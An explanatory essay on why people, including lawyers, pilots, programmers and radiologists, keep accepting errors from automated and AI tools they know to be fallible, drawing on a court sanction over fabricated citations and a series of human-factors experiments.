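# Why experts who know a tool's failure modes keep relying on it

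## What does it mean to rely on a tool known to be flawed?

People sometimes trust an automated tool when it makes a kind of error they could have described beforehand. Researchers usually call this overreliance and have studied it for four decades, first in process plants and cockpits and more recently among people who use AI systems that write text. It is unclear how much it helps to tell people about a tool's weaknesses, because a person can know a weakness well and still not realize that it has affected the answer on the screen.

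In April 2026 the Supreme Court of Alabama sanctioned an attorney who had twice cited nonexistent cases in an appeal over family trusts. Justice McCool (2026), in *Laurie Ibach and Mark Stewart v. Bruce Stewart*, went through his filings citation by citation. After the attorney's opening brief, opposing counsel pointed out that six of its cases did not appear to exist and that quotations attributed to several real cases were not in the opinions. In a footnote to his reply brief, the attorney admitted only to misquoting two law-journal articles. He attributed this to his "first use of an AI research tool", accepted responsibility for not checking the originals, and wrote, "The mistake will not recur." His next sentence cited two nonexistent cases, including one of the six that opposing counsel had identified.

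The court dismissed the appeal. It ordered the attorney to pay $17,200 to the other side and double costs to the court, referred him to the state bar, and barred him from filing there again unless a second attorney signs. One justice wrote that he could hardly imagine how this had happened, short of "using AI to craft the apology for having used AI". Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* cites a research database that lists more than 1,400 cases in which courts have dealt with AI errors. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended a Cleveland attorney on 24 November 2026 over four invented cases and other violations.

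Outsiders cannot tell what the Alabama attorney believed when he filed the reply, and the justices did not try to decide whether he had acted intentionally, recklessly or negligently. He may have had great faith in the tool, or he may have doubted it but faced a deadline. The filings are evidence of what he did, and most of the vocabulary in this field exists to separate what people do from what they think.

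### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

Reliance is acting on a tool's output or leaving a task to it. The attorney relied on his tool when he put its citations into a brief, whatever he thought of them. Trust is the expectation that a tool will perform well. A lawyer who expects accurate summaries from a research tool trusts it, even if she has never opened it.

The standard source for the distinction between trust and reliance is a human-factors review, *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004). It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. Drawing on social psychology, the review argues that beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour such as reliance if circumstances allow. Often they don't allow it. An operator may trust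 an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People also rely on tools for reasons that have little to do with trust, and *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among them. A person can therefore sincerely say that she does not trust a chatbot and paste its answer into a report an hour later, and a survey of trust would not detect her reliance on it.

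Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the tool is. A lawyer has calibrated trust if she expects one bad citation in twenty from a tool that gets one in twenty wrong. Lee and See refined this idea with two more concepts, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes when the tool's capability changes. Someone who trusts a tool that is right 70 times in 100 about as much as one that is right 99 times has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or situation or only to the tool as a whole. A lawyer's trust is specific if, for example, she trusts a tool's description of what a case was about but not its quotations. Both concepts matter here because a person can be right about a tool on average and badly wrong about the kind of case in front of her. Trust is best called calibrated only when it matches the tool's reliability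 both overall and on that kind of case.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished two errors in how people rely on automation, misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance, which means accepting a tool's output when it is wrong or delegating to it when one should not. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a programmer who accepts AI-generated code with a security hole in it. Disuse is underreliance, or rejecting or ignoring output that is right. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Underreliance gets less attention than it deserves. Even in the Alabama case, the justice who joked about the apology allowed that a lawyer's failure to use AI might one day count as incompetence. Parasuraman and Riley had a third category, abuse, for designers and managers who automate a function without due regard for how the people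 around it will then perform. This category is useful because the person using a tool seldom decided what to automate.

Under this definition, whether someone overrelies on a tool depends partly on the outcome. Someone who always follows a tool that is right 99 times in 100 overrelies on it the one time it is wrong, even if checking all hundred answers would have been far worse than accepting the one error. A person can therefore overrely on a tool without having made a bad decision.

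"Automation bias" has a less settled meaning. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses it for overreliance on automated systems in general, which makes it nearly a synonym for overreliance. A narrower meaning is more helpful, in which a person uses the tool's output in place of finding and weighing the evidence themselves. A doctor who reads the software's diagnosis and never looks at the scan shows automation bias in this sense, even when the software is right.

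*Automation*, a report for NASA by the psychologist Skitka, distinguishes two kinds of error that the bias leads to. A commission error is following the tool's wrong advice, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning. Citing invented cases in the Alabama briefs was also a commission error. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when a lawyer cites an overruled case because her research tool did not show the later decision.

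Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system less than the situation calls for, so that its failures go unnoticed. Lee and See cite the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, and it ran aground. Researchers long studied complacency as a problem of monitoring and automation bias as a separate problem of decision-making, until *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) joined them in a single account based on attention. The separate terms are still useful, because a crew can monitor its instruments too little for years without any error resulting.

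### Four things to know about a flaw

Saying that someone "knew the tool was flawed" can mean at least four things. The person may have known that the tool makes mistakes, how often it makes them, under what conditions it makes them, or whether a particular output was wrong.

A lawyer who uses an AI tool to summarise case law might ask it for authorities to support a brief and get forty citations. The figures in this example are invented, but the arithmetic would be much the same with others.

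An expert might know that a tool makes mistakes because its maker prints a notice about it under every answer. The notice gives her almost nothing to act on, because it would be just as true of a tool that failed once in ten answers as of one that failed once in ten thousand.

Suppose she also knows that the tool gets one citation in twenty wrong. She should expect two bad citations among her forty. If the errors are independent, the chance that all forty are sound is 0.95 to the fortieth power, or about 13 percent. She can therefore be fairly confident that the brief contains an error, but she has no idea where it is.

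Knowing when the tool tends to err narrows the search. Suppose thirty of the citations are to well-known appellate decisions, where the tool errs 1 percent of the time, and ten are to obscure state cases, where it errs 17 percent of the time. The expected number of bad citations is still two, but 1.7 of those are expected among the ten obscure cases. If she checks only those ten, and checks them properly, she removes 85 percent of the expected errors. There is still roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one of the other thirty is false.

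She knows the tool better than most users ever will, but that knowledge isn't enough to establish whether the citation she is looking at is real. Any one of the obscure cases has an 83% chance of being real, and she may not be able to spot the fabricated ones by reading them, since language models, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, can present fabricated content in the same fluent and confident wording as fact. She could describe the tool's failure modes (the recognisable ways in which it goes wrong) accurately and still cite an invented case in a filing. Calibrated trust would not prevent this either, because a degree of trust in the tool can't settle whether a particular case exists.

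How a lawyer must check a chatbot's citations depends on the kind of error, and the Alabama filings contain three kinds. Anyone who looks up *Hughes v. Glover*, supposedly an Alabama decision of 1963, will find that the volume and page belong to a Louisiana case about damage to a car. *Ex parte James*, which the attorney cited on trustees who enrich themselves, is a real case, and only someone who opens it will learn that it concerns the funding of public schools. In *Liberty National Life Insurance Co. v. Parker*, the case and the principle are real, and only the quoted sentence is false. A lawyer who knows only that chatbots invent cases will look up the names, find the last two, and feel reassured, because she checked only for the kind of error she knew about.

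In some settings, no check of this kind is possible. Bainbridge made this argument for process plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper that much of this field still starts from. Engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to monitor whether it is doing the job well, which Bainbridge called an impossible task. In a complex process, the operator must know what correct behaviour looks like from moment to moment, which takes special training or displays. The computer also decides faster than a person can and takes more variables into account, so the operator cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge at a more general level whether they seem acceptable. And if the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should win when the two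 disagree.

The lawyer is better placed than Bainbridge's operator to check the tool's output, at least for citations. Law reports exist independently of the tool, and looking up a cited case is much quicker than finding a relevant one. Her position gets closer to the operator's when she asks for a combined summary of forty opinions, because the only full check is to read all forty, which is the work she wanted to avoid.

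This analysis does not apply to one of the Alabama attorney's citations. Opposing counsel had told him in their brief that they could find no record of the case. Users of such tools normally have no such warning about a specific output, yet he cited the case again several times. The opinion does not record whether he had read that part of the brief carefully.

### Knowing the subject and knowing the tool

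An expert may have subject expertise, tool expertise, or both. Subject expertise is knowledge of the field in which the tool is used, such as trust law, radiology or flying. Tool expertise is knowledge of the tool and how it fails. The Alabama attorney was a practising lawyer but, by his own account, was using an AI research tool for the first time. Conversely, the engineer who built the tool can explain in detail why it generates false citations but could not say whether a Nebraska court ever made a ruling that the tool attributes to it.

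Expertise in a tool consists roughly of knowing the three things on which Lee and See say trust in automation is based: performance (what the automation does, and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers meant it for). An expert in the case-law tool would know its record of false citations, whether it retrieves cases from a database or composes likely-looking text, and whether its makers built it for legal research. Someone who knows these things knows roughly how often the tool errs and under which conditions.

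Subject expertise helps more directly in judging whether a particular output is wrong. A lawyer who remembers *Ex parte James* as a school-funding case can reject an output that describes it as something else without any statistics about the tool. But this works only when the output contradicts something the expert already knows, and a false citation for a rule she believes in doesn't. The Alabama attorney's footnote insisted that the legal principle behind his bad citations was "both correct and well-settled". If he was sure of the rule, an invented case that stated it may have looked like what he expected to find. In discussing language models' tendency to agree with their users, Ibrahim and colleagues similarly point out that people are more likely to think an answer is accurate when it matches what they already believe.

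People also probably don't acquire tool expertise just by being told. Bainbridge thought that operators develop a working knowledge of a plant only by using that knowledge and getting feedback on whether it was effective, and that people taught it as classroom theory, without practical exercises, won't understand or remember much of it. A lawyer gets no such feedback if nobody ever looks up her citations. The Alabama attorney doesn't have that excuse, because by the time he wrote his reply, opposing counsel had given him an itemised list of his tool's failures, drawn from his own brief.

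## Do people follow a tool's errors even when they say it can be wrong?

Court filings show what a lawyer did with a tool but rarely what he thought of it. To learn whether people follow a tool's errors even when they believe it can be wrong, researchers have to record both what a person thinks of the tool and what that person does with it, and only a few have tried. They studied students in a simulated cockpit, airline pilots, programming students and law students. In each group, people who had called the tool fallible, or had recently heard that it was, went on to accept its errors. How worrying this is depends on how often the tool was right and when the researchers asked people's opinion of it.

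### A cockpit aid that students rated too low

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared students using a simple flight simulator with and without a computer aid. In the set-up described in Skitka's report to NASA, 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol over a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to watch a set of gauges and a map, and press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Each student faced 100 of these events in a little over an hour, or about one every 40 seconds. If a student missed a gauge in the red zone, it returned to normal after ten seconds.

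Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. It handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, missed six, and on the other six gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The researchers had warned these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, and that the other instruments were always right. Unlike most users of a fallible tool, the students knew where to find the correct answer.

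On average they followed 3.92 of the six false directives. Only one student followed none, and nine of the 39 whose responses Skitka analysed followed all six. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events the aid failed to announce, while students who had no aid missed 0.18 of the same events. The omissions are easier to interpret, because the unaided group's results show that the events were easy to notice for anyone watching. The false directives have no such comparison, because students without an aid never received any. In a second experiment in Skitka's report, on training and two-person crews, the average was similar, at 3.25 of six false directives followed.

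The students remembered the warning. All 40 who had the aid recalled that the gauges were accurate, and all but three said that the aid was not completely reliable. Even those three gave failure rates above zero when the researchers asked for numbers. On average, the students estimated that about 82 percent of the aid's directives were accurate, when the true figure was 94 percent. They thought it gave about three times as many false directives as it did, yet they followed most of the false ones. Too much trust, at least of the kind a questionnaire measures, can't explain that. Lowering their opinion of the aid would have made their trust less accurate and might not have changed what they did.

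It is unclear how students arrived at 82 percent. The average student received 94 directives and refused about two of the false ones. If she recognised only those as false, a tally would have given an error rate of about 2 percent, but she said 18. She may have noticed other errors just after pressing the button, or the warning at the start may have shaped her answer. An estimate given after an hour at a simulator is weak evidence of what she expected when a directive appeared.

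Students' beliefs about the aid's reliability may still have had some effect. Those who estimated a higher rate of false directives followed fewer of them (correlation −0.44) and missed fewer unannounced events (correlation −0.35). The first correlation means that the estimates account for about a fifth of the variation in how many false directives students followed. In her written summary, Skitka reports the opposite, that the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and calls the overall picture somewhat contradictory.

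The table of correlations is probably more accurate than the text around it. The text uses "perceived system reliability" for what was an estimate of the aid's failures, and a slip like that would reverse the finding. The contradiction also disappears if the table is right. Students who believed the aid made them more accurate and students who felt they could leave responsibility for the gauges to it both followed more false directives, and both groups would presumably think it seldom failed.

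Even so, the correlation doesn't establish that doubt made the students careful, because they gave their estimates at the end. A student who watched the gauges for some other reason, such as being conscientious, would have caught more false directives and so reported a higher failure rate.

### The aid still raised their scores

The students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the students without it. On average, they gave about eleven more correct responses on the events where the aid was right and about six fewer on those where it failed.

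In the abstract of their 1999 article, Skitka and colleagues state that participants without automation outperformed those with a very reliable but imperfect aid. That is true of the events on which the aid failed, but not of the total in the NASA report. A reader who knows only the abstract could easily conclude that the students would have been better off without the aid.

A student who followed every directive without checking the gauges would have scored 88. The real students scored only two-thirds of a point more. They caught some of the aid's failures, but they also made mistakes on some events where its directive was correct, which nearly offset the gain.

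Following the aid was reasonable if the alternative was having no aid. Students would have done better to use its prompts but glance at the relevant gauge before pressing the button, at least if they could spare the glance. The score also weights every event equally, which suits a laboratory task better than a cockpit. Eleven extra radio calls would not make up for six wrong actions if one of those was shutting down a healthy engine.

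### Pilots and a fire that was not there

Airline pilots did this in a related experiment. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the traditional dials. According to Aviation Today, a trade publication, the pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. As the pilots prepared, the researchers reminded them that the aircraft had five other indicators of an engine fire besides the alerting system's message. During the flight, the alerting system announced an engine fire, but the other indicators showed nothing wrong.

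Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Those answers show that, by their own standard, the pilots had acted on too little evidence. A pilot might reasonably act on a warning he thinks is probably false, because an unnecessary shutdown is usually survivable and an uncontrolled fire may not be, but the pilots didn't offer that defence.

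The pilots may not have noticed that their actions contradicted their words. When they described their decisions afterwards, they tended to remember other signs of fire that the simulator had never displayed, which researchers call phantom memory. A pilot who believes that a shutdown requires a second sign of fire, and who remembers seeing one, thinks he followed his own rule. He can therefore answer the questionnaire honestly, even though he broke that rule ten minutes earlier.

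This could have happened in two ways. The pilot may have expected the other signs so strongly that he thought he saw them at the time, in which case he followed his rule but applied it to false evidence. Or he may have acted on the message alone, without looking for other signs, and added them only when someone asked him to explain himself. An interview after the flight can't distinguish between the two, and they call for different remedies.

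Either way, a professional's sincere statement that he checked is poor evidence that he did. The same would be true of a radiologist or an editor who reviews a tool's output and later reports that it agreed with everything else she saw. Finding out whether she checked would require a record of what she opened or where she looked.

The simulator may have contributed to the result, because pilots expect emergencies there and are perhaps less likely to suspect a false alarm than on a routine flight. Without a comparison group, it is also hard to say how much of the behaviour was due to the automated message. Aviation Today describes a study by other researchers that did make a comparison, in which 25 percent of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75 percent of crews with automatic sensing equipment. That also suggests that automation influenced the decision, though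 the two groups differed in more than whether a computer had announced a fault.

### Programmers who distrusted AI-written code

One advantage of experiments with generative AI is that participants have often already formed opinions of the technology by using it. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Aware but Unprepared*, surveyed an undergraduate computer security class before assigning any work. They analysed the 61 students who had already used AI programming tools, of whom 31 distrusted the security of AI-written code, 19 were neutral and 11 trusted it. Several of the distrustful students gave good reasons, such as that language models generate code without regard to security or that people have to verify the code by hand.

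The students then did two programming exercises with an AI assistant inside their usual editor. The researchers had secretly trained the assistant to suggest code that worked but was insecure. The first exercise was to encrypt data, and the assistant suggested ECB, a mode that encrypts identical blocks of data identically and so leaves patterns for an attacker to find. The second was to run system commands, and it suggested a setting that can let an attacker insert their own commands. Students could accept, edit or ignore the suggestions. The instructions did not mention security.

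In the encryption exercise, 58 of the 61 students submitted the insecure code. They included 28 of the 31 who had said they distrusted such code, and 10 of the 11 who had chosen "highly distrust". Of the 61 students, 51 had completed a course in security.

Park and colleagues point out that all three students who avoided the flaw came from the distrustful group, and they conclude that a critical attitude is a crucial first step. Three students are too few to support much of a conclusion. If distrust made no difference and three of the 61 students avoided the flaw, all three would come from the 31 distrustful ones about one time in eight.

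Two of those three students avoided the insecure encryption mode by asking the assistant for a secure one in their instructions. They knew some cryptography and used it before there was any output to doubt. Only the third received the insecure suggestion and replaced it, and the same student was the only one in the class to remove the dangerous setting in the second exercise. So the clear evidence of anyone rejecting this assistant's output for security reasons comes from one student out of 61.

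This result may not reflect how programmers behave at work. Park and colleagues counted a student as accepting the suggestion if the final code contained the flaw, and no group did the exercises without the assistant, so nobody knows how many students would have chosen ECB unaided. The students may also have thought security didn't matter for code that would never run outside a classroom, in which case they could consistently believe AI-written code is insecure and still hand it in. That explanation is weaker here than it would be elsewhere, because this was a security class.

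After the exercises, the researchers sent each student a report explaining the flaws in their code and revealing the deception. Among the 21 students whose answers they could match across both surveys, the number expressing distrust rose from 10 to 15. Nobody tested whether those students then wrote safer code. The increase in distrust gives little reason to expect that they did, since 28 of the 31 students who were already distrustful before the exercises had submitted code with the flaw.

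### Law students and "verification drift"

The students in the security class were not warned about the tool or told to check it. Armin Alimardani, who teaches law and technology at the University of Wollongong in Australia, warned his students about generative AI and told them to check its output when he let them use it for an assignment on the law and ethics of self-driving vehicles. The students practised verifying AI output, received feedback on their attempts, and had to submit a note on how they had used the tools. *Borderline disaster* (2025) reports that a notable portion of them still handed in fabricated or inaccurate material.

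In *The sirens song of GenAI*, an article for the Australian legal magazine LSJ, Alimardani writes that wholly invented sources were rare. More often, a student cited a real source for something it did not contain. One student wrote that autonomous vehicles could remove up to nine out of ten cars in urban areas. In the source, that figure applied only to shared robotic taxis combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city. Another student took a correct figure for the tonnage moved by driverless mining trucks and attached it to a year that did not appear in the source. Looking up either source would have confirmed that it existed and was on the right topic, as with two of the citations in the Alabama briefs.

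Alimardani calls what he thinks went wrong "verification drift". A user starts out cautious, knowing that the tool makes things up. After reading pages of confident, well-organised and mostly accurate text, she starts to feel that checking is unnecessary. The University of Wollongong's *Why the use of GenAI in higher education is a cautionary tale* presents drift as part of the explanation for the students' errors. In LSJ, Alimardani more cautiously calls it one possible explanation.

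The caution is right, because nobody observed people checking less as they went on. To show that, a researcher would have to record how much the same person checks at the start of a task and later in it, and find a decline that tiredness or a deadline could not explain. The finished assignments show only that some claims went unverified. Some students may never have checked anything, and others may have checked only that a source existed. Only 28 of the 72 students in the class agreed to let Alimardani study their work, and we don't know whether they were more careful than the rest.

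His own experience as a marker may be better evidence. He knew about these errors, had taught a class on them, and was reading work that he knew involved AI. He still missed several plausible inaccuracies until the study gave him a reason to spend hours on each assignment, comparing every claim with its source. He doubts he would have found many of them otherwise. Lack of time can explain this without misplaced trust, since the check took longer than a marker normally has.

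### What people do after they see a tool fail

People might respond more strongly to errors they have met themselves than to warnings. The University of Michigan Library's *Fake It ‘Til You Make It* describes chemistry students who kept finding citations that AI had invented. Many began comparing records across databases and reading abstracts to see whether a paper fitted. They often spent more than an hour validating references, and some lost interest in using the tools again. Others still let errors through, even though they had been explicitly told to verify.

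Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, used money to measure this kind of adjustment. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. Some people saw the tool fail once, some three times and some five, and everyone then saw a summary of the results. Participants therefore knew how often the tool had failed, which a general warning would not have told them.

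Next, participants bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each one it got right. The researchers drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Because the price did not depend on the bid, participants did best by bidding what they thought the chance was worth. The bid measures reliance because it commits the bidder to using the tool at any price up to that amount.

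The average bid was 27 cents among people who had seen one error in ten, 24 cents among those who had seen three, and 21 cents among those who had seen five. Seeing more errors reduced reliance, as the researchers had predicted, but the reduction was small. Between the first group and the last, the tool's success rate fell by 44 percent, from nine in ten to five in ten, while bids fell by 22 percent. In Lee and See's terms, reliance had poor resolution because it changed much less than the tool's performance did.

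However, people who knew the error rate relied too little on the good version of the tool and about the right amount on the bad one. A chance at 50 cents is worth 45 cents to someone who expects the tool to succeed nine times in ten, but the people who had seen one error bid 27. Some of the shortfall may be dislike of risk, or doubt about their ability to write the good description they had to supply for each new diagram. When the tool failed half the time, the chance was worth 25 cents, and people bid 21.

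Anthis and colleagues also varied which diagrams the tool got wrong. AI systems often fail at things people find easy while managing things people find hard, and the researchers expected failures on the simplest diagrams to put people off more. Bids differed by only about a cent, too little to distinguish from chance. Yet on a questionnaire about AI in general, which asked, for example, whether it increases their productivity, people who had seen the easy failures lowered their expectations more than people who had seen the hard ones. This may be another case where opinion and behaviour diverged, but the effect on opinion was slight, and answers about AI in general may not reflect how much people value one diagram tool. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watch anything about AI did bid less after easy failures when the tool made five errors.

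This experiment tested how people decide whether to use a tool. The researchers judged whether each finished diagram was right and paid out accordingly, so participants didn't have to check. The flight task and the programming exercises, by contrast, required people to recognise a wrong output. A person could choose sensibly which tools to use and for what, and still be poor at noticing when they fail.

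### When to ask people what they believe

The researchers could ask for people's opinions before or after the task, and both choices have drawbacks. Park and colleagues asked beforehand, so their students gave an opinion of AI tools in general rather than the encryption code they were about to receive. Skitka asked afterwards, when the students' own performance could already have influenced their answers. The pilots' phantom memories show how much a later account can differ from what happened.

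The remaining option is to have people rate, during the task, how likely each output is to be wrong before they act on it. But asking this encourages them to examine outputs they might otherwise have accepted. Park and colleagues left security out of their instructions for a similar reason, to see whether students would think of it unprompted.

As a result, none of these studies shows anyone judging a particular output to be probably false and accepting it anyway. The evidence is at least as consistent with the less paradoxical explanation that people believe the tool can be wrong in general but, in a given case, either don't ask whether it is wrong or quickly and mistakenly decide that it isn't.

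The tools also failed far more often than many tools do in practice. In the flight task, students encountered a failure every five or six minutes on average, and the programming assistant was designed to give insecure advice. It is unclear which way this biases the results. Frequent failures give people more chances to learn to check, so users of a tool that fails once a month might catch an even smaller share of its errors. Not checking would also be more reasonable for them, since nearly all of their checks would find nothing.

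The people who had to catch a tool's errors were mostly students too. They had little experience of the work they were simulating and at most a grade or course credit at stake. The pilots were the exception. They had years of training and knew what a real engine fire looks like, and nearly all of them shut down the engine.

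## Does expertise in the subject protect against the tool's errors?

The engine-fire experiment can't show whether the airline pilots' knowledge of their subject helped, because the researchers had no novices to compare them with. Researchers can test this by giving the same wrong output to people with different amounts of training. Most experiments of this kind come from medicine, particularly radiology, where beginners and specialists read the same images. Expertise in the subject protects people from some of a tool's errors, and in one experiment it did so almost completely. But specialists have also overlooked cancers that software failed to mark, and experts in several fields have ignored advice that would have made them more accurate.

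### Radiologists at different stages of their careers

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. In fact, the researchers had chosen its suggestions. The radiologists used BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, which guides decisions such as whether to do a biopsy. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

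When the tool's suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience did about equally well. The inexperienced ones rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly, the moderately experienced 81.3 percent and the very experienced 82.3 percent. When the suggestion was wrong, they rated 19.8, 24.8 and 45.5 percent correctly. The very experienced radiologists got more than twice as many of these mammograms right as the inexperienced ones did, but still got more than half of them wrong.

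The 80 percent and 20 percent figures come from different mammograms, and Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, reports that the researchers acknowledged having no comparison with radiologists who read without AI. The published averages therefore don't show how much of the gap came from bad advice. If beginners would have rated 60 percent correctly alone, good suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and bad ones lowered it by 40. If they would have rated only 40 percent correctly, good suggestions raised it by 40 points and bad ones lowered it by 20.

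When the system's suggestion was correct, all three groups of radiologists still gave a wrong rating on roughly a fifth of the mammograms, so they must have rejected the suggestion in those cases. The experienced radiologists rejected correct suggestions about as often as beginners did but rejected incorrect ones much more often. They were therefore better at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones, which general suspicion of the system would not explain.

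Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, made the comparison that the mammography experiment lacked. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain scans, reading each scan once with a commercial AI program and once without it, at least four weeks apart. On ten scans, the program had marked something harmless as an aneurysm.

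The three beginners rated these harmless spots as certainly free of aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without the program, but in only 7 of 30 with its false marks. Three board-certified radiologists gave that rating 18 times without the program and 14 times with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Three specialists in neuroradiology gave it 19 times in both conditions. Each group had only three people, so one unusually suggestible beginner could account for a good part of the difference between groups.

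The beginners also gained the most from the program. It raised the share of real aneurysms they found from 69 to 100 percent, and the specialists' share from 94 to 97 percent. Beginners who took every mark seriously were more easily misled than specialists, but they may well have been right to rely on the program more.

The largest effect of training comes from a simulation with 20 radiology residents (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*). The residents read 15 fictional breast imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and recommended what to do next. Each report had two versions, one with a suitable estimate and one with a misleading estimate, and each resident saw only one version.

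Residents in their first three years recommended the right course in 77.3 percent of cases when the estimate was suitable and in 45.3 percent when it was misleading. For cancers, where the misleading estimate was too low, their accuracy fell from 92 to 48 percent. Residents in their fourth and fifth years, who had completed a rotation in breast imaging, were right in 90.7 percent of cases with a suitable estimate and 89.3 percent with a misleading one. Their odds of following a misleading estimate were about 10 percent of the junior residents' odds, though with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 30 percent.

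These trainees were much harder to mislead than the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment, most likely because the trainees read text in which someone had already described the findings. A resident who knew which findings call for a biopsy could work out the answer without the AI. A radiologist with a mammogram first has to decide what is there, and a suggestion can influence what she sees. The misleading estimates were also off by at least 33 percentage points, which may have made them easier to reject.

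Even in this favourable setting, residents who classified the findings correctly despite a misleading estimate still recommended the course that matched the AI's error 19.4 percent of the time. The pilots who shut down an engine similarly acted against a rule they had stated themselves.

### Cancers the software did not mark

A false mark gives the reader something to inspect, but when the software misses a cancer, the reader has to find it without a prompt and may search less carefully because there is none. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's breast-screening service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers detected a median of 71 percent when they read alone and 39 percent when they had the AI.

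These readers could recognise most of the cancers, because they found them when working unaided. But knowing what a cancer looks like is of little use to someone who doesn't look closely at the part of the image that contains it. The study was small, and its test set contained many more AI errors than a screening service would encounter, so the drop in detection may be quite different in ordinary practice. The study also doesn't show whether detection would have dropped more among beginners.

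The neuroradiologists may have done so well with false marks because a mark directs attention to one artery, where an experienced reader can recognise a harmless loop. An unmarked abnormality could be anywhere in the image, so catching the software's omissions means doing the whole search again.

### Pathologists who met the AI halfway

Experts can also end up with a wrong answer without adopting the tool's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people who work in pathology, most of them with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They did this alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. Laboratories need such estimates because a genetic test can give a false negative if the sample contains too little tumour. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell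 on the right side of 25 percent, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing.

In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7 percent), a pathologist whose unassisted estimate was on the correct side of the cutoff ended up on the wrong side, as did the AI. In 29 others, the AI helped a pathologist move from the wrong side to the correct one. The average error still fell with AI assistance, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown.

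On average, the pathologists' final estimates fell about halfway between their own first estimates and the AI's. Suppose a pathologist correctly estimates 20 percent for a sample, sees that the AI estimated 40, and settles on 30. Her final answer is wrong, but this is hardly automation bias in the narrower sense, because she gave her own judgement as much weight as the AI's. Averaging two estimates is often a good policy, though it will sometimes make a correct estimate wrong.

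The 7 percent figure is also hard to interpret. It is out of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the risk was higher when the AI was wrong. But nobody repeated the task without AI. People often give different numbers when they judge the same image twice, two weeks apart, so some of the 38 crossings would probably have happened anyway.

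More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. On a scale where 0 means keeping one's first estimate and 1 means adopting the AI's, the average was 0.51. Reliance was 0.06 lower with each step up through four bands of experience, a difference of 0.18 between pathologists with less than 5 years' experience and those with more than 15. But the scale measures only how far they moved toward the AI's estimate, not whether their estimates improved, so the experienced pathologists may have resisted good estimates as well as bad ones. Also, only two of the 28 pathologists had less than 5 years' experience.

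### A heart-sound aid that kept getting worse

A tool that used to work well can also deteriorate, for example because of a technical fault or a change in the data it receives. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether people with medical training would notice this kind of decline. Their 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI recommendation. The recommendation was right for nine of the first ten sounds, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. During the last ten, the researchers also showed a visual trace from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

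Participants classified 81 percent of the sounds correctly in the first block and 58 percent in the last. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without being asked that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said it had become less reliable.

Every recommendation in the last block was wrong. With only two possible answers, following all of them would have given a score of zero, and tossing a coin would have given about 50 percent. Participants scored 58 percent, so they ended up agreeing with about 42 percent of the recommendations, though they would have made some of those mistakes without the AI. In the first block, they would have done better to follow every recommendation, since 90 percent were right.

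Half of the participants had to record their own classification before they saw the AI's, a form of cognitive forcing. The researchers expected this to help, but it made no difference overall. People who answered first finished the last block with 52 percent correct, compared with 65 percent for people who saw the recommendation first. This is weak evidence that answering first does harm, because the result is surprising and comes from a single block of ten sounds with 24 people in each group.

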